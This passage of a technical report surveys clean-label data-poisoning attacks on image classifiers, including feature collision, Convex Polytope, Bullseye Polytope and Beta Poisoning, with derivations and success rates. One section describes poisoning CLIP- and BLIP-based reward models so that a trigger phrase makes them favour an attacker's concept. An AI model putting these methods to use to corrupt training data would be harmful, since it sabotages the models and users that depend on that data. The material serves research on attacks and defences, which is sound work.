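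The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets. The clean head was 99.5% accurate, so it must already have misclassified about five of them, but that hardly changes the result. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, or a score of about 5.5 on the base side, so the poisoned heads typically misclassified their targets by a wide margin.

Test accuracy fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst. The average loss is about two of the 1,099 test images, one of which is normally the target, so a victim who monitored overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice.

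Yet the decision boundary rotated substantially, with an average angle of 23 degrees between the clean and poisoned weight vectors. Such a large rotation with so little loss of accuracy suggests that the weights moved mainly in directions where ordinary dog and fish images hardly differ, as Koh and Liang had found with their altered images. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data, so the attack might still work if the victim stops training early.

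In a second version of the experiment, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, and the success rate was again 100%. Shafahi's group describe this limit as Koh and Liang's, but it is looser, and changes of one or two whole levels can survive in an ordinary image file.

The researchers also added 900 cat images as a third class. The three-way head was 96.4% accurate on clean test images, and one poison image was enough to cause misclassification for each of 100 randomly chosen targets.

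These results are unusually favourable to the attacker. Shafahi's group attribute their 100% success to a head with more weights than training images, and warn that such success is not generally possible. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates on CIFAR-10 with a known ResNet-18 extractor and 500 poisons among 50,000 training images. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% of trials when pixels could change by up to 8 levels, 25% at 16 levels and 35% at 22 levels. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the victims may have adjusted the extractor as well as the head. Still, knowing the extractor does not guarantee success on every task.

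### Why a collision may not transfer

The poison collides with the target only in the feature space of the attacker's network, $f$. Another extractor, $f'$, has different weights and responds to different details of the picture. The small pixel changes that make a dog resemble a particular fish under $f$ may do almost nothing under $f'$, so the poison's features stay close to those of other dogs. A head trained on $f'$ then classifies the poison correctly without moving its boundary. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ in this way if they were trained from different random weights.

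An obvious remedy is to make the poison collide with the target in several substitute networks at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, by Chen Zhu and colleagues (not the Zhu of Mei and Zhu), tested this approach. For $k$ poisons and $m$ substitute extractors, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{\lVert f_i(x_j)-f_i(x_t)\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(x_t)\rVert^2}.$$

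The denominator stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. But every poison now has to match hundreds or thousands of features in every network, and the easiest way to do this is often to make the target visible in the poison. In one example, where the target was a fish and the base images were hooks, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. An annotator could notice that, and the poisons might still not match the target's features in a network outside the set.

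### Surrounding the target

Chen Zhu's group therefore dropped the requirement that each poison match the target. Their Convex Polytope attack places several poisons in feature space so that the target lies inside their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For two poisons the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle.

A point in the hull is a weighted average of the poisons' features:

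$$f(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^k c_j f(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

A linear head gives the same weighted average of their scores:

$$s(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^k c_j\,s(x_j).$$

If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features and every poison has a positive score, the target's score must be positive too. For instance, if a poison with score 2 has a weight of one quarter and a poison with score 4 has a weight of three quarters, the target's score is 3.5. With several classes, the argument applies to the score difference between the base class and each rival. The poisons can be far from the target and from one another, and the head's weights don't matter as long as it classifies all the poisons as the base class.

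Conversely, if the target is outside the hull, some flat boundary between the target and the hull's nearest point has every poison on one side and the target on the other. A linear head with that boundary would resist the attack, but the victim's training may not produce that head, so the attack can still succeed.

In practice, the target will almost never lie exactly inside the hull in the victim's feature space. The hull of five poisons has at most four dimensions, while the features have hundreds. The margin condition extends naturally to this case. For any point $u=\sum_j c_jf(x_j)$ in the hull,

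$$s(x_t)\;\ge\;\sum_j c_j\,s(x_j)-\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f(x_t)-u\rVert.$$

The target's predicted label flips if its distance from the hull is small enough relative to the poisons' scores. Surrounding the target tolerates more error than colliding with it because the target can be near any point of the hull, not just near one of the poisons.

To find the poisons, the attacker minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\big\lVert f_i(x_t)-\sum_j c_{ij}f_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(x_t)\rVert^2},$$

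with a limit on the pixel changes and a separate set of weights $c_{ij}$ for each substitute network. The algorithm holds the images fixed while it finds the best weights, takes one gradient step on the images, clips the pixels and repeats. It also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each substitute network at every step. The poisons therefore have to work against many slightly different networks without the attacker storing them all.

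The experiments used CIFAR-10. Each victim's feature extractor was trained on 48,000 images, and its linear head on 500 others, 50 per class. The attacker poisoned five ship images, 1% of the head's training set, to make the classifier label one frog image as a ship, and repeated this for 50 frog images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. The attacker had 18 substitute networks from six architectures. Six victims used the same architectures with different random initializations, and two used architectures that the attacker's networks did not.

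Feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time against any victim, while Convex Polytope approached or exceeded 50% against most of them. Even these rates came from tests that favoured the attacker. The substitutes had trained on the same 48,000 images as the victims' extractors, and the researchers chose training settings that made the heads overfit so that the heads would fit the poisons.

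### Placing the target at the centre

Convex Polytope has no reason to move the target further into the hull once it has crossed the edge. A target near the edge in the substitute networks can easily fall outside in the victim's. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), by Aghakhani and colleagues, fixes this by giving every poison the same weight. It minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\big\lVert f_i(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_j f_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(x_t)\rVert^2},$$

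which puts the poisons' average on the target.

Feature collision moves every poison's features to the target's, while the Bullseye objective moves only their equally weighted average there. The two objectives therefore differ, although Chen Zhu's group wrote that equal weights would turn their objective into feature collision. For example, if two poisons have features −1 and +1 and the target is at 0, the Bullseye objective is zero, but the feature-collision objective is zero only when both poisons are at 0.

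Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation. On the same frog-and-ship task, 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. A version that averaged features over three random dropout patterns took 88 minutes. Its success rate, averaged over the course of the attack, was about 7 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's.

To test whether centring the target caused the improvement, Aghakhani's group tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were more equal, especially against unfamiliar architectures. This supports centring as the explanation over the simpler one that any fixed weights would work.

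The attack's success depends a good deal on the choice of classes. It succeeded 41% of the time over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair and eight victims. The success rate was 58% when the victim had to classify the target as "truck" but only 16% when it had to classify it as "airplane". Both papers used a single pair, frog and ship, for their main comparison, so those results are at best a rough guide to the attack's success on other pairs.

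Attacks usually failed because the victim's training set contained clean images of the target's class close to the target. The head often put some of the poisons in that class too, so their scores were negative and the hull argument no longer applied. Adding poisons raised the success rate from 28% with three to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. As the number of poisons grew, the share that the head classified as ships rose from 82% to 89%, but the poisons' average did not generally get closer to the target.

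With five poisons, the attack's success rate rose from 4.5% at a pixel-change limit of 0.01 to 33% at 0.03 and 40% at 0.05, then changed little at higher limits. An attacker who wants clean-label poisons can therefore use a limit of 0.05 and do about as well as with the researchers' usual limit of 0.1, which they acknowledge leaves noticeable noise.

The attacker can also replace the target's features with the average features of several photographs of the same object. With five views of a car, five poisons made the victim misclassify about 50% of the views that the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with one view. This matters when the target is a physical object, because the attacker cannot predict exactly how it will be photographed at test time.

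### How much the attacker loses without the extractor

The benchmark study *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested the three attacks under the same conditions, and Aghakhani's group tested the benchmark's published poisons on more victims. The attacker knew one extractor and could change pixels by at most 8 levels. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 25 of the 2,500 images used to train the head. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the attacker used 250 poisons. The table gives success rates in per cent.

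| Victim's extractor | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: known to the attacker | 22 | 33 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10: same architecture, different weights | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10: other architectures | 4–7 | 4–8 | 6–9 |
| TinyImageNet: known to the attacker | 49 | 14 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet: other architectures | 2 | 1 | 10.5 |

When the attacker knows the feature extractor, Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest of these attacks. Han and colleagues likewise found that it succeeded in 95–100% of their CIFAR-10 trials. Convex Polytope does worse than plain feature collision on TinyImageNet, so surrounding the target does not always help when the attacker knows the network.

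None of the attacks transfers well from a single substitute. Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 85% to 10% even when the substitute differs from the victim's network only in its trained weights. The higher rates in the frog-and-ship experiments depended on up to 18 substitutes trained on the victim's own pre-training data. When Aghakhani's group trained the substitutes on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope both fell to 20–25%. Keeping the extractor secret therefore makes the attack much harder, though users of standard public networks usually cannot do so.

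### Collisions in newer extractors

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) applies feature collision to CLIP and to BLIP, another network trained on images and text. The attack targets a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a generated image. Developers use its scores to train image generators. The reward model consists of a frozen CLIP or BLIP and a small network trained on its features, using pairs of images in which annotators have marked the better one.

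The attacker wants the reward model to favour a certain concept whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, such as strawberries when the prompt contains "fruit". The attacker alters an ordinary fruit picture so that the frozen encoder gives it nearly the same features as a strawberry picture, then submits it for annotation beside a deliberately worse image. If the annotator prefers the altered picture, the reward model learns to give high scores to strawberry features.

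When poisons made up 2% of the data and changed pixels by at most 8 levels, the reward models ranked images containing the attacker's concept higher in 88–100% of test pairs, compared with 8–56% for models trained on clean data. These ranges cover six concepts and two types of reward model. The feature distance fell sharply as the pixel limit rose to about 8 levels and changed little above that, so these newer encoders also allow close collisions with small pixel changes.

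Unlike the earlier collision papers, Duan and colleagues also tested the clean-label claim on people. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs. They preferred the altered image in 92% of pairs and flagged only one altered image as suspicious. The alternative was always worse by design, so the preference is less impressive than it sounds, but the low number of flags is direct evidence that people can miss a collision.

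The experiment differs from a targeted attack on a linear head because the attacker aimed at a whole concept instead of one test image, and the trained part of the reward model has several layers. The margin argument still applies in a weaker form, with $\lVert w\rVert$ replaced by the maximum rate at which the trained network's score can change with the features. The hull argument does not apply, because a non-linear head can classify every poison as the base class and still assign a target inside their convex hull to another class.

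## How gradient attacks and feature collision are related

For a logistic head, feature collision is closely related to Koh and Liang's gradient attack. A collision makes two of the three factors in the influence formula large without requiring the attacker to compute a Hessian.

### One formula for both attacks

The following derivation is original to this report. It applies Koh and Liang's influence formula to a poison whose label is the opposite of the target's true class, on a logistic head without an offset. The two labels have opposite signs, so adding the poison $x_p$ to the training set raises the target's loss by approximately

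$$p_t\;\, p\;\, f(x_t)^\top H^{-1} f(x_p).$$

Here $p_t$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the clean head gives to the wrong label for the target and for the poison, and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss on the clean data, including the regulariser.

The factor $p_t$ is large when the head's prediction for the target is already uncertain, and the attacker can change it only by choosing a different target. The factor $p$ is large when the clean head assigns a low probability to the poison's label. The inner product is large when the poison shares features with the target, especially features that vary little among the clean images.

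An ordinary base-class image has a small $p$ because the head already classifies it correctly. Feature collision gives that image the target's features, so the clean head assigns it to the target's class and $p$ rises to $1-p_t$. This is almost 1 when the head classifies the target confidently. The inner product becomes $f(x_t)^\top H^{-1} f(x_t)$, which is always positive and large for unusual targets.

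The estimated rise for an exact collision is therefore

$$p_t(1-p_t)\, f(x_t)^\top H^{-1} f(x_t),$$

which is the leverage that the target would have if it were a training example. This agrees with advice that Shafahi and colleagues give on choosing a target. They recommend outliers, where the boundary can move without affecting many other images, and points near the boundary, which need less movement. Outliers have a large inner product, and $p_t(1-p_t)$ is largest at the boundary.

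A gradient attacker increases the same product in small steps. Each step moves the image's features along $H^{-1}f(x_t)$ and across the boundary towards the target's class, which raises $p$. The attacker can also use an image with the target's own label by making the inner product negative. A collision would be useless in that case because it would train the head to classify the target correctly.

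### Why a collision is not the exact maximiser

Among feature vectors of a given length, the inner product is largest for the one that points along $H^{-1}f(x_t)$, not $f(x_t)$. These two directions differ most when the clean images vary much more in some directions than in others.

Suppose, for example, that

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=(1,0),\qquad f(x_t)=(3,1),$$

and that positive scores indicate the target's class. An exact collision has $p=0.95$ and an inner product of 19, which multiply to 18. A poison of the same length with features $(1.8, 2.6)$ has a lower $p$, 0.86, but an inner product of 31.4. Their product is 27, so the estimated effect is about half as large again. This poison relies more on the second feature, where the clean data do little to hold the weight in place.

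A longer vector would do better still. Doubling the poison's features doubles the inner product and also raises $p$ in this example, so the formula has a maximum only if something bounds the features. In practice the pixel limit bounds them, and it may rule out both the collision and the vector for which the formula gives a higher value.

A higher value in the formula does not always mean a better attack, because the formula describes only the head's initial response. An exact collision succeeds whenever the retrained head learns the poison's label, however far the weights have moved. The poison at $(1.8, 2.6)$ can fail even when the head learns its label.

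### Targets with a large margin

The factor $p_t$ reveals a weakness of local gradients. A target with a margin of 5, meaning a score of 5 on the correct side, has

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^5}\approx0.0067.$$

The estimated effect of any poison on its loss is therefore tiny, although retraining may still change the prediction.

This can happen when the target has a feature that the clean training images lack. Suppose the clean images fix most of the weights, and those weights give the target its score of 5. One other feature has a value of 2 in the target and zero in every clean image. The weight on that feature starts at zero, and only the regulariser, with $\mu=0.2$, penalises changing it.

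The attacker adds an exact collision. The formula predicts that the target's loss will rise by

$$0.0067\times0.9933\times\frac{2^2}{0.2}\approx0.13,$$

which is far too little to change the prediction. Retraining in fact lowers the target's score from 5 to −0.88. The head now misclassifies the target, whose loss has risen by 1.22, about nine times the estimate.

The estimate is too low because the logistic loss is almost flat at a margin of 5 and becomes steep only near the boundary. Estimating the target's score instead of its loss avoids the factor $p_t$. In this example, the score estimate is a fall of 19.9, which is much too large but predicts the class correctly. The error now comes from assuming that the poison's gradient stays at full strength throughout training, when it shrinks as the head learns the poison's label.

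Margins of this size are ordinary. Koh and Liang released the code for their attack on 30 photographs of one dog. A copy of it, notebook.community's *Attacking multiple test images at once*, records an average training loss of 0.0040, excluding the weight penalty. An image with a margin of about 5.5 has that loss.

Small gradients for confident targets may explain why some gradient attacks fail, but this has not been established. They should matter less in Koh and Liang's attacks on single targets than the example suggests. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, and $p_t$ multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same positive number, so it cannot change the direction of a step. $p_t$ also grows as repeated retraining brings the target closer to the boundary. A confident target may simply be harder to flip because its score has to fall further. Koh and Liang did not report whether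 their 256 failures had unusually large margins.

The explanation is more plausible for the attack on all 30 photographs. The gradient of their average loss weights each photograph by its $p_t$, so the attacker's steps initially favour those the head is least sure about. After the attack, 14 photographs kept their correct label, three of them with more than 96% confidence. This is consistent with the attacker having neglected targets the head was confident about, but those three could have kept their labels for other reasons.

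### Comparing 57% with 100%

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with Koh and Liang's 57%. Both attacks used one poisoned example against a linear head, with the same feature extractor and task, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Koh and Liang | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Alter one of 1,800 training images | Add one image to 1,800 |
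| Starting image | From the training set | From the test set |
| Pixel limit | Must round to the same 8-bit image | Squared-distance penalty, or at most 2 levels out of 255 |
| Targets | 591 test images that the clean head classified correctly | All 1,099 test images left after removing duplicates |
| Search | 100 steps, with retraining after each | Up to 1,000 steps, without retraining |
| Head training | To convergence, with a weight penalty in the released code | Adam optimiser for 100 passes, with no weight penalty stated |
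| Success with one poison | 57% | 100% |

Whether an attack alters an image or adds one probably matters little in itself. The estimated effect of altering an image is the effect of adding the new version minus the effect of adding the old one. A correctly classified image with a margin of 5.5 has $p=0.004$, so the old version usually contributes almost nothing. But Koh and Liang could only alter images already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues could start from any suitable image.

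The tighter pixel limit may also matter less than it seems, because even such small changes moved the altered images' features a long way. But moving features far in a direction that helps the attack may be easier than moving them to a particular target.

Too few steps could explain some failures. For the attack on 30 photographs, the notebook on notebook.community loads a result labelled with 2,000 iterations, at a quarter of the step size used in the single-target experiment. Koh and Liang evidently thought it worth running that attack for much longer than 100 steps, so their method may be able to exceed 57% with one image.

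Regularisation is a more serious difference. The released code adds $\frac{0.001}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss, equivalent to $\mu=1.8$ in the summed form. This setting comes from the attack on 30 photographs, and the 57% experiment may have used a different one. Shafahi and colleagues mention no penalty and report a training loss below 0.00001, less than 1/400 of the loss in notebook.community. A loss this low corresponds to a margin of at least 11.5. Their heads almost certainly had much weaker regularisation, if any.

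Weak regularisation favours a collision because the attack depends on the head learning the poison's label. In the example with one extra feature, an exact collision flips a target with margin $m$ only if

$$c^2>2m\mu,$$

where $c$ is the value of the extra feature. With $m=5$, the target needs $c$ above 4.2 when $\mu=1.8$, but only above 0.42 when $\mu=0.018$. Weaker regularisation also tends to increase the margin, but this offsets only part of the difference.

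A gradient attack can work even when the retrained head doesn't learn the poison's label. In notebook.community, the head gives the poisoned fish image only a 33% probability of being a fish and so misclassifies it, yet the attack still flips 16 of the 30 dog photographs. An exact collision could not flip its target in that situation, because the head would give the target and the poison the same score. Shafahi and colleagues report that their heads classified every training image correctly in all experiments, so those heads did learn the poisons' labels.

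The choice of targets does not explain the gap, because the clean head misclassified only a few of Shafahi and colleagues' targets. The gap also nearly disappears when Koh and Liang's attacker can alter ten images.

Collision was extremely reliable on a head that could fit all its training data, but the figures do not show how much of the 43-point gap comes from the method. Neither paper ran a fair test, which would give both attackers the same starting image, pixel limit, number of steps and regularisation.

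### What each attacker needs to know

An attacker who uses gradients to target one image needs the extractor, the training images and labels, the target image, and the head's loss and regularisation. To alter an existing training image, the attacker also needs a way to replace it in the victim's collection.

A collision attacker needs only the extractor and the target, and doesn't need to know how many other images the victim has or whether the victim will train a logistic head or an SVM.

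The extra knowledge lets the gradient attacker retrain the classifier and check whether the target has changed class before submitting the poison. A collision attacker can measure how closely the poison's features match the target's, but cannot tell whether the victim's head will learn the poison's label or whether other training images lie close to the target. With a substitute data set, a collision attacker could run a similar but less certain check.

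### Does poisoning a linear classifier need two-level optimisation?

Cinà and colleagues asked this question about indiscriminate attacks in 2021. They noted that targeted attackers could use feature collision, or the later attacks that surround the target, with much less computation than solving the two-level problem requires. Attackers who wanted to raise the overall error had no similar alternative. To provide one, Cinà and colleagues proposed Beta Poisoning, the heuristic described earlier that places a mislabelled blend of images where the attacked class is densest.

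The attacker collects $N$ examples $x_j$ of the attacked class and looks for the poison that maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p-x_j\rVert^2}{h}\right).$$

This is an estimate of how densely the class fills the space around $x_p$. The width $h$ is the average distance between pairs of examples.

To reduce the number of variables, the attacker builds the poison as a weighted sum of randomly chosen images,

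$$x_p=\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_i x_i,$$

and adjusts only the weights $\beta_i$, which give the method its name. After each gradient step, the attacker clips the pixels to the permitted range. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST images with 784 pixels, and 30 worked best for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 pixel values.

Beta Poisoning does not closely approximate the solution to the two-level problem. In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues showed that the validation loss was highest when the poison lay far from the data, in a corner of the permitted region, but Beta Poisoning put it in the middle of the attacked class. The influence formula helps explain why a central position can still work. A mislabelled example there has a large $p$ and resembles many of the examples the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. As with a collision, the attacker ignores $H^{-1}$ and relies on resemblance.

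Cinà and colleagues found that their results on handwritten digits also held for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The heuristic also worked on tasks with three classes of digits, which the gradient attack on SVMs by Biggio's group cannot handle.

How much time Beta Poisoning saved depended heavily on the classifier. It made 100 MNIST poisons in about 11 seconds, while the gradient attack took two to three minutes on an SVM and four to eight minutes on logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, Beta Poisoning made 75 poisons in less than 9 seconds, while the gradient attack on logistic regression took between 1.8 and 4.9 hours. One likely reason is the size of the linear system in each gradient step. For logistic regression, the system has an unknown for every weight, but for an SVM it involves only the margin support vectors and the offset.

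These experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that an attacker who can add many mislabelled examples to a small training set does not need two-level optimisation to damage a linear classifier. In the timing tests, poisons made up 20% of the training data. The classifiers also worked directly on pixels, where the attacker can average images freely. With a frozen network, a blended photograph's deep features need not be the average of the original photographs' features, so the attacker would have to search for an image with the desired features, as in feature matching.

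Beta Poisoning can also be easy to detect because its poisons cluster tightly around the mean of the attacked class, as Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) observed in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. One of their filters flags examples unusually close to their nearest neighbours, and another flags examples too close to the other class's mean. Both separated the poisons from the clean images perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and made only a few errors on the harder CIFAR-100.

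Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, which a real defender could not do without knowing which examples were poisons. They also used a 20% poisoning rate. Their nearest-neighbour filter averages distances over the closest 10% of the data, so it may work less well when there are too few poisons to fill that neighbourhood. They left attacks designed to evade the filters to future work.

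### The main attacks compared

The table compares the gradient attacks with alternatives that take less compute. Convex Polytope, the attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target with poisoned examples in feature space.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge needed | Main cost | Conditions that can make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Indiscriminate | Training data and SVM settings | An SVM update and a small linear system at each step | The attack point becomes a reserve point, or someone corrects its label |
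| Mei and Zhu | Chosen weights | Training data and learning algorithm | Retraining at each step, plus a linear system for logistic regression | The attacker can alter too few examples, or the search stops at a poor local optimum |
| Koh and Liang | Targeted | Extractor, training data, head settings and target | Retraining, a linear system and backpropagation through the extractor at each step | Rounding erases the change, or the search ends too early |
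| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | Targeted | Extractor and target | Backpropagation through the extractor at each step | The victim uses another extractor, the head does not learn the poison's label, or clean images of the target's class lie too close |
| Convex Polytope | Targeted | Target and one or more extractors, which may be substitutes | Backpropagation through every extractor at each step, plus a search for the best weights | The target falls outside the hull in the victim's feature space, or the head puts some poisons in the target's class |
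| Beta Poisoning (Cinà and colleagues) | Indiscriminate | Examples of the attacked class | A short search over a few blending weights | Someone corrects the labels, or a filter finds the cluster of poisons |

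## Why frozen features usually make poisoning easier

Shafahi and colleagues attacked a linear head on Inception v3 and needed only one poison to flip each target. When they attacked a different network and let the victim retrain all its layers, one poison was not enough. Because the experiments used different networks and different data, they don't prove that freezing the extractor made the difference. But there are four reasons to expect freezing to help the attacker: the poison can't change the extractor, the head's training problem is convex, the extractor is often public, and the training set is often small relative to the number of features. Each reason has exceptions, some of them large.

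### The extractor cannot react to the poison

An attacker who knows the extractor can compute a poison's features before submitting it, and the victim's linear classifier will train on exactly those features. In end-to-end training, every layer can change, so the network can learn to give the poison and the target different features. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) therefore describes feature collision as working only if the extractor stays much the same after the poison enters the training set.

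However, freezing the extractor keeps an image's features fixed only if its pixels stay the same. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* repeated the Convex Polytope attack with five poisons among 500 training images and a frozen ResNet-18 that the attacker knew. The attack succeeded 88% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the researchers flipped the target left to right at test time, because the flipped image has different features.

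The extractor's training also matters. The 88% success rate came from an extractor trained with the Adam optimiser and without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). With augmentation and the more common stochastic gradient descent, the success rate was 12% in the study's appendix and 19% in its main text. In both cases the extractor was frozen and the attacker knew it, so freezing alone does not make a classifier easy to poison.

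### The head's response is predictable

A regularised linear head has a single optimum, and an attacker who knows the training data can use the implicit gradient to calculate how poisoned points will move it. A deep network's weights, by contrast, may differ from one training run to the next. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out that the implicit-gradient approach covers only a limited class of learners and is too complex for neural networks.

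An attack is easier to plan when the attacker can predict how the classifier will respond to poisoned data, but that response may not help the attacker, and feature collision doesn't use the prediction.

Shafahi's group use convexity for a different purpose, to argue that training will find the global minimum and so fit the poison. They describe that minimum as having zero loss, but no finite weights give a logistic loss of zero, and without a penalty the weights keep growing as the loss approaches zero. The attack only requires the head to eventually give the poison its assigned label.

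### The attacker may already have the extractor

Many practitioners build on the same few public networks, and Shafahi's group use this to justify assuming that the attacker knows the extractor but not the training data. An attacker who guesses the wrong extractor loses most of the advantage. In the benchmark comparison described earlier, attacks built with a single substitute extractor succeeded about 10% of the time or less against other networks.

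A large poisoning budget can partly make up for not knowing the extractor. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* also tested feature collision with 250 poisons, a tenth of the training set. Poisons made with one network succeeded against unfamiliar extractors 17% of the time, while those made with several architectures at once succeeded 69% of the time.

Public networks also help attackers whose victims train from scratch. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used publicly available ImageNet classifiers to make poisons that worked on new networks with random starting weights. A public extractor helps more against a classifier trained on frozen features, because the attacker then has the victim's exact features.

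### There may be more features than training images

Shafahi's poisoned dog-and-fish training set had 1,801 images, each with 2,048 features. If the images' feature vectors are linearly independent, a linear classifier can give each image any score independently of the others, so it can fit the poison's label and still classify every clean training image correctly.

For problems with more than two classes, Shafahi and colleagues compare the number of training images with the number of features multiplied by the number of classes. Having fewer images than that product does not guarantee that the head can fit arbitrary scores, because it has to produce a score for every class on every image. With 2,701 images and three classes, an exact fit would mean satisfying 8,103 equations with only 6,144 weights. Their three-class head still classified all its training images correctly, because correct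 classification requires less than an exact fit to arbitrary scores and these images were evidently easy enough to separate.

An attack can also succeed when images outnumber features. The CIFAR-10 transfer test in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* had 2,500 training images, while a ResNet-18 produces 512 features. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time against the known extractor, but feature collision succeeded only 22% of the time. Having more features than images may therefore matter more for an attack that relies on the head fitting individual poisons closely.

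The researchers also varied the size of the training set while keeping poisons at 1% of the images. Feature collision succeeded about 2% of the time with 5 poisons in 500 images, 22% with 25 in 2,500 and 18% with 500 in 50,000. Convex Polytope succeeded 19% of the time with 500 images, 33% with 2,500 and 4% with 50,000. Success rates showed no consistent trend with size, so a small data set is not automatically easier to poison when the share of poisons stays the same.

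A linear head may need fewer poisons, but getting them into a small data set may also be harder. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners tend to curate small, specialised data sets carefully, while they often scrape large ones from the web. Even when a data set is scraped, an attacker who controls one website can supply only a limited share of the images. In the benchmark study's searches of Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

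### A worked example with ridge regression

The following example, which is original to this report, shows how the number of features, the regulariser and a fixed extractor together help an attacker.

There are two classes with ten training images each. Every image has a class coordinate, which is +1 or −1, and a private coordinate, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all the others. The private coordinate represents whatever is unique to that image. The target belongs to class +1 and has its own private coordinate.

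The victim uses ridge regression, which fits a linear model by squared error with a penalty on large weights:

$$\frac12\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The model has no offset and assigns an image to class +1 if its score is positive. When trained on the clean images with a negligible penalty, it gives the target a score of 0.95.

The attacker now adds one poison that has exactly the target's features but the label −1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the new weight on the class coordinate, $a$, and the new weight on the target's private coordinate, $v$:

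$$a=\frac{19}{22+\mu},\qquad v=-\frac{1+a}{1+\mu}.$$

The target's score is $a+v$.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Class weight $a$ | Private weight $v$ | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.86 | −1.86 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | −1.23 | −0.39 |
| 1.22 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.79 | −0.60 | +0.19 |

The model fits the poison's label almost entirely through the private coordinate, which the target shares but no clean training image uses. The class weight hardly changes, so the model still classifies ordinary images correctly. The penalty shrinks the private weight much more than the class weight, because only one training image uses the private coordinate. The attack fails when the penalty exceeds about 1.22.

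Adding clean data barely helps the victim here. With 100 images per class instead of ten, the attack still works at penalties up to 1.02. But if the images had no private coordinates, the model could adjust only the class weight. One poison would then leave the target's score at about 0.90, and the attacker would need more than 20 copies to flip it, outnumbering the 20 clean images. The example therefore supports the argument about spare features better than the argument about small data sets.

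The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the poison's private part still has length 1 but overlaps with the target's by only $r$, and the rest lies in a direction that no other image uses. With a negligible penalty, the smallest weights that fit every label give the target a score of

$$0.86-1.86\,r.$$

The target flips if $r$ is above about 0.46. At a penalty of 0.5, the overlap has to be above about 0.69.

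Suppose the victim also trains the extractor, which learns to move the poison to the base side, with a class coordinate of −1 and no private overlap with the target. The poison then looks like an ordinary image of class −1, and the target's score is +0.95. Even if the poison kept all of the target's private coordinate, the score would be +0.91, because the class coordinate accounts for most of the poison's label. With a negligible penalty and complete private overlap, the extractor only has to move the poison's class coordinate slightly past zero to defeat the attack.

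Real features do not divide so neatly into shared and private coordinates, and regularisation can have the opposite effect in a different attack. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) analysed a backdoor attack on ridge regression that uses mislabelled examples carrying a trigger. In settings resembling MNIST, with about 1% of the data poisoned, a stronger penalty tended to make the attack more effective.

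In Granziol and Flynn's mathematical model, the clean inputs are random and contain no information about the labels. The trigger's weight therefore competes only with noise in the other weights, and a stronger penalty can reduce that noise more than it reduces the trigger's effect. In the example above, by contrast, the poison's private coordinate competes with a class coordinate that 20 images support. Their result is a reason not to assume that more regularisation always weakens poisoning, but it gives little evidence about clean-label attacks on one unaltered image.

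### Retraining every layer after a collision

Shafahi's group tested poisoning when the feature extractor is trained instead of frozen. They used a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. The victim started from these trained weights, added the poisons to the data and trained every layer for ten more passes at a very low learning rate. This is end-to-end training, but it favours the attacker much more than training from scratch, because the attacker knows the starting weights and the network has little time to change.

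The first experiment used an airplane as the target and one poison made from a frog. Before retraining, the poison's features overlapped with the airplane's, so the collision had worked. After retraining, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, the airplane's were still among those of the other airplanes, and the last layer's boundary had not visibly moved. The researchers concluded that the early layers had changed how they extract features. A collision exploits small imperfections in those layers, and training on the poison with its frog label corrects them.

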